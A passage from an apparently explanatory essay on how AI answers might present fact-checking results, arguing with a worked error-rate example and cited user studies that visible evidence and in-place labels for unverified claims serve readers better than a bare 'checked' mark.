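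Another problem with a "checked" mark is that a selective policy gives it to the riskiest claims, which can still be wrong more often than skipped claims even after they pass. In the forty-claim example, suppose the check catches 60% of wrong claims and rejects 5% of right ones. About 5.8 of the eight risky claims would pass, and 1.3 of those would be wrong. So 22% of the marked claims would be wrong, compared with 2.5% of the claims the system skipped. The check would have to catch about 96% of errors for marked claims to be as reliable as skipped ones.

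Showing readers the evidence for a claim is more useful than showing a tick beside it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw retrieved passages judged AI-extracted data about as well as people who saw the full source. Explanations written by a language model also let people judge quickly, but made them less likely to notice errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a convincing but wrong explanation can leave readers worse off than no explanation.

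Evidence for every claim would clutter the answer, though, and take time to read. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used a fact-checking tool on an article and reached an average of six verdicts in sessions of about 24 minutes. They picked out 73 of the 161 highlighted claims themselves rather than relying only on the tool's suggestions. But they had come to check an article, and someone asking a chatbot a quick question may check much less.

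An answer could keep most of this information out of the main text. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) proposes a small summary at the end of a text that shows highlights when the reader opens it. This might reduce the implied truth effect, but it needs testing, because readers may form an opinion before they reach the summary. Failed claims that stay in the answer should therefore be visibly labelled where they appear. The Varnholt biography could give the year as 1976 with a link to the catalogue, and say "no source found" beside Aarhus. A line at the end could state how many claims the system had checked, and readers could request the evidence for each one.
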